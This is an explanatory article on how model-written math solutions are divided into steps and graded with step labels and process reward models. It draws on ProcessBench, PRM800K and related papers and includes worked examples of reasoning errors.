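# Dividing model-written math solutions into steps and classifying step errors

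## What it means to grade a solution step by step

A language model that solves a math problem usually writes out its working before it states an answer. Final-answer grading compares only that answer with a known correct one. Step-level grading divides the working into steps and gives each step a label, in the simplest case "correct" or "wrong". A step is the smallest unit of a written solution that receives its own label. Researchers use step labels to measure how often models reason badly and to train other models to detect bad reasoning.

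Two people can agree on every equation in a solution and still report different numbers of errors. One may divide the text into longer steps, or attribute an early mistake to the last line. Datasets of graded reasoning differ in these ways, so their error rates differ too.

### Grading the final answer

Step-level datasets take most of their problems from older benchmarks that grade only the answer. The easiest of these is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, each solved in two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH include problems as hard as those in the mathematical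 olympiads. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to check solutions to such problems, and even these annotators hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach.

A program can grade final answers on MATH and GSM8K without anyone reading the working. On MATH, the model puts its answer in a box, and the program standardizes the notation (so 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same) before comparing it with the reference answer. GSM8K answers are all integers, so comparing strings is enough.

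Top scores under final-answer grading are now too close to 100% to separate one strong model from another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 editions of AIME and HMMT, two American high-school competitions. Final-answer grading also can't be used for proof problems, which have no final value to compare. For the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, MathArena used a jury of language models, followed by a human review of every solution. GPT-5.5 scored 98%, but Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 78% on the final-answer competitions, scored 47%. Because the problems were different, the drop doesn't measure how many errors were hidden behind correct answers, but it does suggest that a good answer score is a poor guide to the quality of the written argument.

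### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) illustrate false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by an unsound process. One of their examples simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. In a more ordinary example, a solution finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still correct.

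Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give a real example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. Final-answer grading gives this solution full marks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this way of grading incongruous in a subject that has valued proof since Euclid.

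Solutions that reach the right final answer are much more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is hard. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Among the solutions with a right final answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but stronger ones have the same fault. Mang and colleagues gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 reached the right answer on 29 of them, but used unsound reasoning on 4 of those. o4-mini reached the right answer on 25 and used unsound reasoning on 12 of those. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because the questions were ones on which a smaller model's right answers had all been false positives.

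To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made a model answer problems without writing any working. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. This rose to 83% for problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without a derivation, compared with 63% for other false positives. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers during pretraining. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. They do show that a model can often reach the answer by some means other than its written argument.

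The best evidence on models of 2026 concerns a related fault, which Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. A hacked solution gets the answer by guessing, numerical search or incomplete enumeration instead of the derivation the problem calls for. In mathematics, their detector flagged 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% of solutions to competition problems and 41.3% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Ren and colleagues also worked out, across mathematics, physics and chemistry, how many of each model's right answers were hacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, at 8.2%, and GPT-5.5 had 21.0%. The highest share, 44.1%, belonged to GPT-4.1, an older model that they included as a weak reference.

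The detector takes a vote among language models. It agreed with human experts on about three quarters of the solutions they had labelled, missing 40 of 103 hacks and wrongly flagging 32 of 190 clean solutions. Because misses outnumbered false alarms, Ren and colleagues treat all their hacking rates as lower bounds. That inference holds only where hacking is common. If both error rates stay the same, false alarms outnumber misses when fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacks, as is the case for most of the newer models. But the detector flagged almost nothing on the easy problems, so its false alarm rate cannot be the same on all problems.

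A solution can be a hack even if every step is true. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers around 200,162 for primality and multiplied candidates until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a search instead of the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer correct, and a grader who checks each step for truth would find no errors.

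### Labelling the steps

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of training a language model with outcome-based feedback, which covers only whether the final answer is right, and with process-based feedback, which covers the individual steps. They used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and reported two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and the trace error rate is the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

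One version of the model was trained to imitate human-written solutions, and another was trained only on its own attempts that reached the right answer. Their final-answer error rates were almost equal, at 22.3% and 23.5%, but their trace error rates were 11.4% and 19.8%. The trace error comparison is noisy. The rates fell to 4.8% and 7.9% if both annotators had to agree on a mistake, and rose to 18.0% and 31.7% if one annotator was enough. The version trained on human-written solutions had the lower rate under both rules, but the choice of rule changed each rate more than the training method did.

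The annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. All steps before the marked one were labeled "correct", and that step and every later one were labeled "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

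One result from Uesato and colleagues counts against the need for step labels. They trained a reward model, which scores solutions, on final-answer correctness alone. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, so it had apparently learned to recognise bad steps without being trained on step labels. They warned that this may happen only on problems where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. That is true of grade-school arithmetic, as the 3.5% figure from *ProcessBench* confirms, but not of Olympiad problems.

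*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the harder MATH problems with far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 human labels that rate steps as positive, neutral or negative, covering 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. The paper tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems, more than either the model trained on outcomes or a majority vote among the candidates. On recent Advanced Placement and AMC exams, which the underlying model could not have seen, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model scored 63.8%.

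That comparison was uneven because the two reward models had learned from different training data. Lightman and colleagues corrected for this in a smaller experiment, where the large reward model supplied the labels instead of humans and all the smaller models learned from the same solutions. The models trained on step labels still did better. They attribute the milder result on GSM8K to scale, saying that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels and that the advantage appears when step labels are plentiful.

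Researchers train a process reward model, or PRM, to score each step of a solution. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues estimates, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so one low probability is enough to make the score low. Sixteen steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.85, but if one of them drops to 0.01, the score falls below 0.01.

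PRMs are trained on labels, which are expensive to collect from people. *LeanPRM* (2026) still lists PRM800K as the human-labelled example, alongside later methods that estimate labels automatically from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

The alternative to a PRM is a critic model, a general language model prompted to find the errors in a solution. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) treats PRMs and critics as the two types of process supervision. A critic can explain what is wrong, whereas a PRM returns only a number. When Zheng and colleagues compared the two in 2024, the critics were better at locating errors than the open PRMs of the time, which performed poorly on problems harder than those in MATH.

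### A solution in sixteen steps

One problem in PRM800K is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, where 20! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The steps below, numbered from 0, paraphrase a model's attempt.

0. The goal is the largest integer that divides both numbers.
1. One way is to factor both into primes and look for common factors.
2. 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴.
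3. To factor 20!, use the fact that it is the product of the integers from 1 to 20.
4. For each prime up to 20, count its multiples in that range.
5. There are 10 multiples of 2.
6. There are also 5 multiples of 4, 2 of 8 and 1 of 16.
7. So the power of 2 in 20! is 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18.
8. There are 4 multiples of 5, so the power of 5 is 4.
9. There are 6 multiples of 3 and 2 of 9, so the power of 3 is 8.
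10. There are 2 multiples of 7, so the power of 7 is 2.
11. The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 have one multiple each, so their powers are 1.
12. Therefore 20! = 2¹⁸·3⁸·5⁴·7²·11·13·17·19.
13. The greatest common factor takes the lowest power of each common prime.
14. The common primes are 2 and 5, and the lowest powers are 9 and 4.
15. The greatest common factor is 2⁹·5⁴ = 512·625 = 320,000.

Step 2 is false. The product 2⁵·10⁴ is 320,000, and the correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶·5⁵. Steps 3 to 13 are correct, and none of them uses the factorisation of 200,000. Step 14 takes the exponent 9 from step 2 instead of the correct 6, and step 15 multiplies the result out correctly. The right answer is 2⁶·5⁴ = 40,000. The model could have caught the error at the end without factoring anything, because 320,000 is larger than 200,000 and so cannot divide it.

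Final-answer grading shows only that this attempt failed. The PRM in use at that stage of the data collection gave it a score of about 0.011, which also rates the attempt as a whole. Step labels should reveal more, but first someone has to decide how many steps there are. The text has sixteen, though steps 5 to 7 together carry out a single count. The grader also has to decide whether only step 2 is wrong or whether the two steps at the end that build on it are wrong too. The mistake in step 2 could be an arithmetic slip, a fact that the model misremembered (the original wording begins "I know that"), or a claim that needed a justification and had none.

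## Where one step ends and the next begins

The attempt at the greatest common factor has sixteen steps because the model wrote it on sixteen lines. Before collecting labels for PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues trained the model that writes the solutions to put each step on its own line. They sampled solutions in that format, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them for a single pass. This training was meant to teach only the layout. A program could then split every solution at its line breaks.

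The amount of work on each line still varies. To find the power of 2 in 20!, the model used three lines (steps 5 to 7). To find the power of 3, it did the same kind of count on one (step 9). If it had made an addition error, a grader would have marked one of three lines wrong in the first case and the only line wrong in the second.

The method also works only with models trained this way, so anyone who collects solutions from other models has to find the steps some other way.

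### Line breaks and blank lines

The simplest option is to split at line breaks. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with solutions to GSM8K problems, citing PRM800K as precedent. But its solutions came from MetaMath-7B, an existing open model for mathematics, whose line breaks were less reliable. They divided the solutions to ten problems wrongly, and the annotators had to renumber the steps by hand.

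Some steps in other solutions contain no reasoning. One nine-step solution reaches X = 4 at step 6, and its last three steps are "The value of X is 4", "4" and "The answer is: 4". Another solution has three steps, the last of which is "#### 18", the format GSM8K uses to mark a final answer.

The size of a step also depends on the kind of solution. MR-GSM8K contains ordinary word problems, problems that ask for a solution in code, and reversed problems, which give the answer and ask for one of the inputs. A step averages about 14 words in the ordinary and reversed problems but about 5 in the code, where a line such as "total_days=60" counts as a step.

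Many recent papers split at blank lines instead. *ConfSpec* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up reasoning models, defines a step as a coherent logical transformation but in practice ends each step at the next blank line. *Believe Your Model* (2026), which monitors a model's confidence while it reasons, also splits at blank lines because this keeps paragraphs whole.

Splitting a solution at blank lines can cut a single thought in two. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed in *STEPWISER* that models tend to leave a blank line before and after an equation, so the equation and the sentence that introduces it become separate steps. The effect is stronger in models that reason at length before they answer. Blank lines divide their working into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

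Some of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected for *ProcessBench* had many blank lines and were split into short fragments, while others had few and packed several pieces of reasoning into a long paragraph. Because twelve models wrote the solutions, annotators could not have applied one standard to all of them.

### Breaks inserted by another model

Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced every line break with a space and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, to insert blank lines without changing the text. The reformatted solutions averaged about 5 steps for GSM8K problems, 6 to 7 for MATH problems, and 7 to 9 for Olympiad-level problems.

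The model changed the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Zheng and colleagues removed a solution if its final answer had changed. This check would miss a change that affected only the working, such as a corrected sign in the middle of a derivation, and the annotators would then be grading a line that the original model never wrote. At a rate below 0.5%, such changes could affect at most about 17 of the 3,400 solutions in the benchmark.

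A more important limitation is that what counts as a step depends on how Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divides the text. The steps are more uniform than before, but some still contain several inferences, as in the cosine example below.

### Models that mark their own steps

Xiong and colleagues returned to the idea of training the model that writes the solutions, but they wanted it to mark steps by content. Under their rules, a step should serve a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one self-contained calculation, and its lines should follow from one another without interruption. A new step should begin when the solution enters a new phase, such as moving from finding an answer to checking it.

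To produce training examples, Xiong and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems, and they kept up to four correct ones per problem. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then divided each of those solutions into steps eight times, following the rules. They kept a division only if it reproduced the original text exactly, a stricter check than the one in *ProcessBench*. Finally, they trained the first model on these examples to mark the beginning and end of each step as it wrote.

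They did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from an average of 9.6 steps per solution under blank-line splitting to 6.0, and the 7-billion-parameter model went from 9.9 to 6.8. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems barely changed (44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model, and 73.3% both times for the larger). The solutions became about 4% to 5% longer, so each step contained more text.

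Fewer steps also reduced the labelling work, because Xiong and colleagues labelled each step automatically by having the model complete the solution 16 times from that point and checking the answers. Even with fewer steps, labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs for the larger model.

All the training examples were correct solutions, so they give the model no guidance on where to divide a failed one, which may change direction halfway or stop making sense. This matters because the method is meant to help find errors. The trained model also marks only the solutions it writes itself, so dividing a dataset of existing solutions would still require another model to apply the rules.

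### Cuts where the model is unsure

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, ignored the layout and the content and used the model's confidence. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a range of possibilities with different probabilities. The confidence at token i is

c(i) = p(token i | the question and all earlier tokens),

the probability that the model gave to the token it actually wrote. Liu and colleagues ended a step wherever this fell below a threshold, which they set so that 2% of all tokens were below it. They took the figure of 2% from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, citing it for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. Even if that is right, it has no clear bearing on how long a mathematical step should be.

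The argument for cutting a solution where the model is uncertain is that those points are more likely to be real decisions. A model is usually very confident at line breaks, so they are little help in finding where it could have gone wrong. In solutions written by a version of the Mistral model, formulas made up about 4% of the tokens but contained 21% of the cuts. Another 29% of the cuts fell on conjunctions, and only 2.7% on line breaks. A few fell in the middle of a word.

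Many steps like these stop partway through an equation, so a person could not sensibly grade them. To train a PRM, Liu and colleagues labelled each step automatically by sampling eight continuations from it and checking whether any reached the right answer.

The boundaries also depend on which model supplies the probabilities. In solutions written by a Llama model, 6.7% of the cuts fell on line breaks, more than twice the share for Mistral. The two models wrote different solutions, so some of this difference may come from the text. *Believe Your Model* similarly allowed a cut where the model's probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens. The resulting steps were too short, so it imposed a minimum length.

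### One conclusion per step

The most exact definition comes from Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*. They represent a solution as a directed acyclic graph, a network of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a conclusion, and the arrows run to it from the earlier results it depends on. They write a step as

Γ → v, by rule f,

where Γ is the set of earlier results that the step uses, f is one basic operation, and v is the new result. A step applies exactly one operation and reaches exactly one conclusion.

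Under this definition, expanding (x + y)² takes three steps:

- Write the square as a product, (x + y)(x + y).
- Multiply out to get x² + xy + yx + y².
- Combine the middle terms to get x² + 2xy + y².

Most people would write a chain of equalities on one line, but if each equality is its own step, the label "wrong" identifies a single operation. In step 2 of the greatest common factor example, 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴, only the first equality is false. A grader could mark that equality alone if it had its own step.

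The definition does not specify what counts as a basic operation. Zhang and colleagues give examples (a single algebraic operation, a substitution, one use of a named lemma) but no complete list. Their own expansion does not follow the definition strictly, because its last step both reorders yx as xy and adds the two terms. They accept that a conclusion can be separated from its justification in more than one way, but argue that a problem's graph can be made unique if each step has only one conclusion.

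Steps still vary in size when a model applies the format. Zhang and colleagues reproduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's 33-step solution to a 2025 AIME geometry problem about the area of a heptagon drawn around a triangle ABC. Eleven of the steps only restate given information, such as AD = 4. By contrast, step 31 chooses coordinates for the triangle and works out the positions of six other points. It also gives side AC a length of 42, when the true length is 91. This is valid because the new triangle has the same area as the original and the points divide its sides in the same ratios, so the heptagon's area doesn't change. To check step 31, a grader would have to supply this separate argument or find it in the justification.

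For proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Zhang and colleagues use much larger units, with one point in the graph for each lemma. In their graph for a 2025 problem, one point stands for the result that the only solution to 1/a + 1/b + 1/c = 1 in positive integers with a < b < c is 2, 3 and 6. That result needs a short proof of its own. A graph of lemmas shows whether a proof is missing a major part, but if a lemma were marked wrong, the reader would still have to search its proof for the mistake.

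Zhang and colleagues assume that every step is correct and examine how the steps fit together, leaving the checking of individual steps to PRMs or algebra software. Their definition of a step is still useful for grading because it specifies what a grader has to check: the earlier results, the operation and the conclusion.

### What a good step contains

Four requirements for a step emerge from this work. A step should be complete, with both a claim and the reasoning for it, as Zheng and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues emphasise. It should be self-contained, so that a reader can understand it from the problem and the earlier steps alone. It should be checkable, meaning that it contains a claim that could be false. Finally, it should contain only one inference, a limit that comes from Zhang and colleagues, so that a label of "wrong" refers to one mistake.

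In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a model is simplifying the absolute value of a fraction that contains the complex number z = x + yi. Splitting the solution at blank lines puts "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" in one step and the equation it introduces in the next. The first step makes no claim, so it cannot be false. A grader who has to label it will presumably call it correct, which raises the count of correct steps even though the grader has checked no reasoning. Keeping the sentence and its equation in one step solves the problem.

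The model that marks its own steps makes a much longer step, containing the sentence, the equation and all the algebra that follows. Part of that algebra is right, including the expansion of the numerator, but the model simplifies the denominator, z − i + 2, to (x + 2) + yi, when it should be (x + 2) + (y − 1)i. It then calculates the size of the fraction by adding terms from the numerator and the denominator together instead of dividing. Xiong and colleagues present this longer step as the more coherent one, and it is easier to follow. But it is worse for locating errors, because a single label of "wrong" covers a correct expansion and two different mistakes. Blank-line splitting put the incorrect denominator in a step by itself.

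*ProcessBench* supplies an example of a paragraph with three inferences. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. Its next step observes that the cosine is symmetric about 180° and argues as follows:

- Therefore cos θ = cos(180° − θ).
- Therefore cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°).
- Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).

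Only the first inference is wrong. Symmetry about 180° means that cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives the correct answer, n = 152. The substitution and subtraction that follow apply the false formula correctly. The annotators gave the whole paragraph one label and marked it as the first error.

This step is complete, self-contained and checkable. The only requirement it fails is that a step should contain a single inference. This matters little for *ProcessBench*, because annotators looking for the first error would have stopped at the same formula if the paragraph had been split into three steps. A dataset that labels every step would be affected more, because it would need a rule for labeling the two valid inferences that start from a false result.

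Making each step complete tends to lengthen it, which conflicts with the limit of one inference per step. A reasonable compromise for human grading is to make each step one claim together with the reason given for it, including any sentence that introduces an equation. The expansion of (x + y)² could then stay a single step, because a grader can check it at a glance and would gain little from giving it three labels. The denominator in the complex-number example would get its own step.

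### Experiments that change the cuts

Xiong and colleagues come close to testing how much the choice of segmentation alone affects the results. They trained some judge models, which assess the steps of a solution, on steps divided at blank lines, and others on steps marked by the model that wrote the solution. They then measured how well each judge located errors in *ProcessBench*, using a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

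Self-marked steps raised the judge's score when Xiong and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes out an assessment and gets a reward when its verdict matches the label. The score rose from 32.4 to 36.1 under one rule for producing the labels and from 31.0 to 36.2 under a second. With supervised training, in which the judge learns to output the label directly, the scores hardly changed (27.5 to 27.2 under the first rule, 23.9 to 24.1 under the second). Xiong and colleagues suggest that longer, more coherent steps remove noise from the labels, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise.

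Scores changed more on some individual problem sets than on average. Under the first rule, the supervised judge gained 5.6 points on GSM8K and lost 5.0 on MATH. The judges trained by reinforcement learning improved on all four problem sets under both rules, which makes their gain more convincing.

Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation. The self-marked solutions came from a model with extra training, so the two judges were trained on different solutions as well as different steps. The test may also have favoured the judge trained on self-marked steps. Another language model had already divided the *ProcessBench* solutions into logical units, which probably resemble self-marked steps more than they resemble fragments between blank lines.

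In a cleaner experiment on a different question, Liu and colleagues took trained PRMs and changed only the points in a solution at which they read the scores. They used each PRM to choose the best of 64 solutions, rating each solution by its lowest score.

| Process reward model | Usual scoring points | Right answers at usual points | Right answers at five random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama version | Low-confidence tokens | 90.45% | 90.22% |
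| AdaptiveStep, Mistral version | Low-confidence tokens | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |
| ER-PRM | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |

The largest difference is 1.14 points, in favour of the random cuts, so the exact position of the cuts mattered little for choosing among finished solutions. It matters more for locating errors, because a grader who has to name the wrong step needs the boundaries in the right place, while a PRM can reject a bad solution if its score is low anywhere after the mistake.

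Zhang and colleagues tested whether their graphs depend on which model draws them by comparing graphs made by the model that wrote a solution with graphs made by other models. Their overall score, which combines right answers with how many of the conclusions are used later in the solution, stayed between 23.8% and 25.5%, and the general shape of the graphs was statistically equivalent. This is good evidence that the method gives stable totals, but it doesn't establish that two models would draw the same boundary around a particular mistake.

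None of these experiments gave human graders the same solutions divided into steps in two different ways. That comparison is needed to find out whether step length affects which errors people notice, separately from the arithmetical effect of merging steps on the error rate.

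## Positive, neutral and negative labels

Lightman and colleagues define the three labels of PRM800K in terms of one another:

- A step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify.
- A step is positive if it meets the conditions for neutral and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Every other step is negative.

Positive and neutral steps pass the same quality tests, but only positive steps make progress. A step that fails any of the quality tests is negative, even if what it states is true.

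Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading or are poor suggestions but still technically valid. In that passage, a positive step only has to be correct and reasonable, so a sensible restatement of the problem would be positive, but under the definitions above it is neutral because it makes no progress.

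In the greatest common factor example, the labeller marked step 0, which states the goal, as neutral because it is not incorrect but makes no progress. The labeller also marked step 1 as neutral, although it proposes factoring both numbers into primes and the rest of the solution follows that plan. The labeller marked step 2 as negative because it factors 200,000 incorrectly, and labelling ended there.

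The labeller then rated four alternatives the model had generated for step 2. One reached the same false factorisation with more working and was rated negative. The other three suggested a fact or a method without calculating anything (one proposed a factor tree for 200,000) and were rated neutral. The record for this problem therefore has five neutral labels, two negative and no positive.

### OpenAI's instructions to labellers

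OpenAI gave its PRM800K labellers much longer instructions for the second phase. These instructions use the names Great, Okay and Bad for positive, neutral and negative. A fourth option, Unsure, is for statements that the instructions don't cover.

A Great step has to meet four conditions:

- **Correct.** Nothing it states is wrong.
- **Verifiable.** A labeller can confirm it in about 30 seconds, with a calculator for simple sums or a quick web search for a theorem.
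- **Appropriate.** It fits the steps before it. It may also point out an earlier mistake that nobody had noticed.
- **Insightful.** It is something a smart person might reasonably try.

An Okay step meets the first three conditions but adds nothing substantial. It might repeat a known fact, remark that the problem is hard or offer encouragement.

A step is Bad if it contains a false statement, even if most of the step is right. It is also Bad if it contains gibberish or off-topic text, draws a conclusion that doesn't follow, takes an approach that makes no sense for the problem, or refers to a picture that isn't there.

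Some true steps are Bad as well. Suppose a step states, without any working, that

(x² + 3x − 2)(2x² − x + 5) = 2x⁴ + 5x³ − 2x² + 17x − 10.

This step is correct, but most people would need pencil and paper to check it. OpenAI told labellers to mark such a step Bad because the solution doesn't explain it well enough. If the step listed the nine separate products, they could mark it Great.

The rule about verification makes the label depend on the labeller, since someone with more practice might do the expansion mentally. It also makes the label depend on how the solution is divided into steps. A long calculation that may take too long to check on one line could get three Great labels if it were spread over three lines.

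A step can also be Great even if it doesn't lead to the solution. To solve x² + 3x − 12 = 0, many people would first look for two whole numbers with a product of −12 and a sum of 3. No such pair exists, so the solver has to use the quadratic formula. The attempt is still sensible, and its failure isn't obvious in advance. OpenAI wanted labellers to accept attempts like this so that the model would learn to recover from them. A Great label here is harder to reconcile with the definition of positive that requires progress towards the solution.

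*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes the values −1, 0 and 1 as recording whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. The caveat about the right path fits PRM800K well, but correctness is too narrow a description of its labels, because a correct step still gets −1 if it is hard to check or heads into an obvious dead end.

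OpenAI accepted that some cases would be unclear. If a problem involves n!, a step that writes out n! = 1·2·…·n might be Great, because recalling the definition is the first move towards a solution, or Okay, because everyone knows the definition. Labellers could choose either. OpenAI told them to use Unsure sparingly, and planned to review those cases and update the instructions.

### Powers of 2 and a missing case

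One example in the instructions asks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A solution begins by listing powers:

2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 8, 2⁴ = 16, 2⁵ = 32, 2⁶ = 64, …

The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. Since 10,000 is a multiple of 4, 2^10,000 ends in 6. The early lines listing the powers are Great because they help reveal the cycle. If the list goes on too long, further lines only delay noticing the cycle, so they are Okay. OpenAI let labellers switch from Great to Okay anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰.

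A solution might correctly list the first ten powers of 2, one per step. A labeller who switches from Great to Okay at 2⁶ gives five of each label, while one who switches at 2¹⁰ gives nine Great labels and one Okay. Both have followed the instructions. If Okay counts as correct, both find an error rate of 0%. If it counts as wrong, the first finds 50% and the second 10%, even though every step is true.

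If the list continued to 2⁴⁰, a labeller could reasonably mark that step as Bad, because another rule says a step is Bad if it leads into a repetitive pattern that should obviously stop. A correct power of 2 can therefore get any of the three labels, depending on how many powers came before it.

The second example is a solution to x² + x = 0:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0.
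3. Answer: x = −1.

The solution has lost the root x = 0, but only the answer is Bad. The first step is Great, and the second is Great or perhaps Okay, since a reader may wonder what happens when x is 0.

Step 2 is valid because it makes a true conditional claim, and the solution could still have dealt with x = 0 on the next line. The error comes when the solution presents −1 as the complete answer. Without the words "if x is not 0", step 2 would be invalid, because dividing by x requires ruling out zero first. The solution would miss the same root, but the error would come one step earlier.

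OpenAI also gave a version in which the task is to prove that the equation's solutions are whole numbers. If the proof checks only −1 and its last line says the proof is complete, that line is Bad. If the proof also states that the remaining case, x = 0, is a whole number, every line is Great. Labellers therefore had to judge the last step partly by what the proof had left out.

### Two phases of collection

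In the first phase, which supplied about 40,000 labels (5% of the dataset), labellers rated several candidates for each step. The solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none were positive. If every candidate was negative, the labeller could write the step.

This procedure often produced long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made very slow progress. One neutral step does little harm, but a solution made up of them may never reach an answer. Other solutions had so many negative steps that people had to correct them constantly.

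In the second phase, Lightman and colleagues generated whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. In each of ten rounds, they used their best PRM so far to select high-scoring solutions with wrong answers, because these were most likely to contain mistakes that the PRM had missed. They then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected up to that point.

| | First phase | Second phase | Combined |
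|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions ending in the right answer | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps counted as correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

The first phase had far more right answers but a lower share of correct steps, probably because labellers rated many bad candidate steps that never became part of the finished solution. In the second phase, most solutions were wrong, but a typical one had several acceptable steps before its first mistake.

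Neither column estimates how often the model makes errors in ordinary use, because labellers steered the solutions in one phase and the researchers used the PRM to select convincing wrong solutions in the other. Lightman and colleagues also give no separate share for neutral steps, so it's unclear whether "correct" includes them. Counting the labels in the published data would settle this. The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, including the quality-control labels and unfinished tasks that the researchers left out of training.

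### Treating neutral as right or wrong

Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label so that they could postpone the decision about ambiguous steps. Their PRM estimates the probabilities p(positive), p(neutral) and p(negative) for each step, which add up to 1. The score for a step can then be either

p(positive) + p(neutral), if neutral counts as positive, or

p(positive), if neutral counts as negative.

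"Let's Verify Step by Step" compares two ways of scoring a whole solution with a process reward model (PRM): multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one. It also compares counting neutral steps as positive with counting them as negative. It tests all four combinations on 500 MATH problems, using the PRM to choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem.

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
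|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

When a solution's score was the product of its step scores, counting neutral steps as positive raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500. When the score was the lowest step score, counting them as positive lowered accuracy by one problem. Lightman and colleagues called the differences minor and used the product, with neutral as positive, for their other results.

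All four results came from one PRM trained on three labels, so the test doesn't show whether a PRM trained on two labels would have done better or worse. It also can't show that neutral labels are harmless for counting errors, because choosing a solution depends only on which one has the highest score, and a change that lowers all the scores together can leave their order unchanged.

Suppose two three-step solutions to the same problem both open by restating the question. The PRM gives this opening step a probability of 0.10 for positive and 0.88 for neutral. Solution A's other two steps score 0.95 each under either rule. Solution B's other two steps score 0.95 and 0.05, because the last one contains a mistake.

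| | Neutral as positive | Neutral as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Score of solution A | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.88 | 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.09 |
| Score of solution B | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| Steps scoring below 0.5 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

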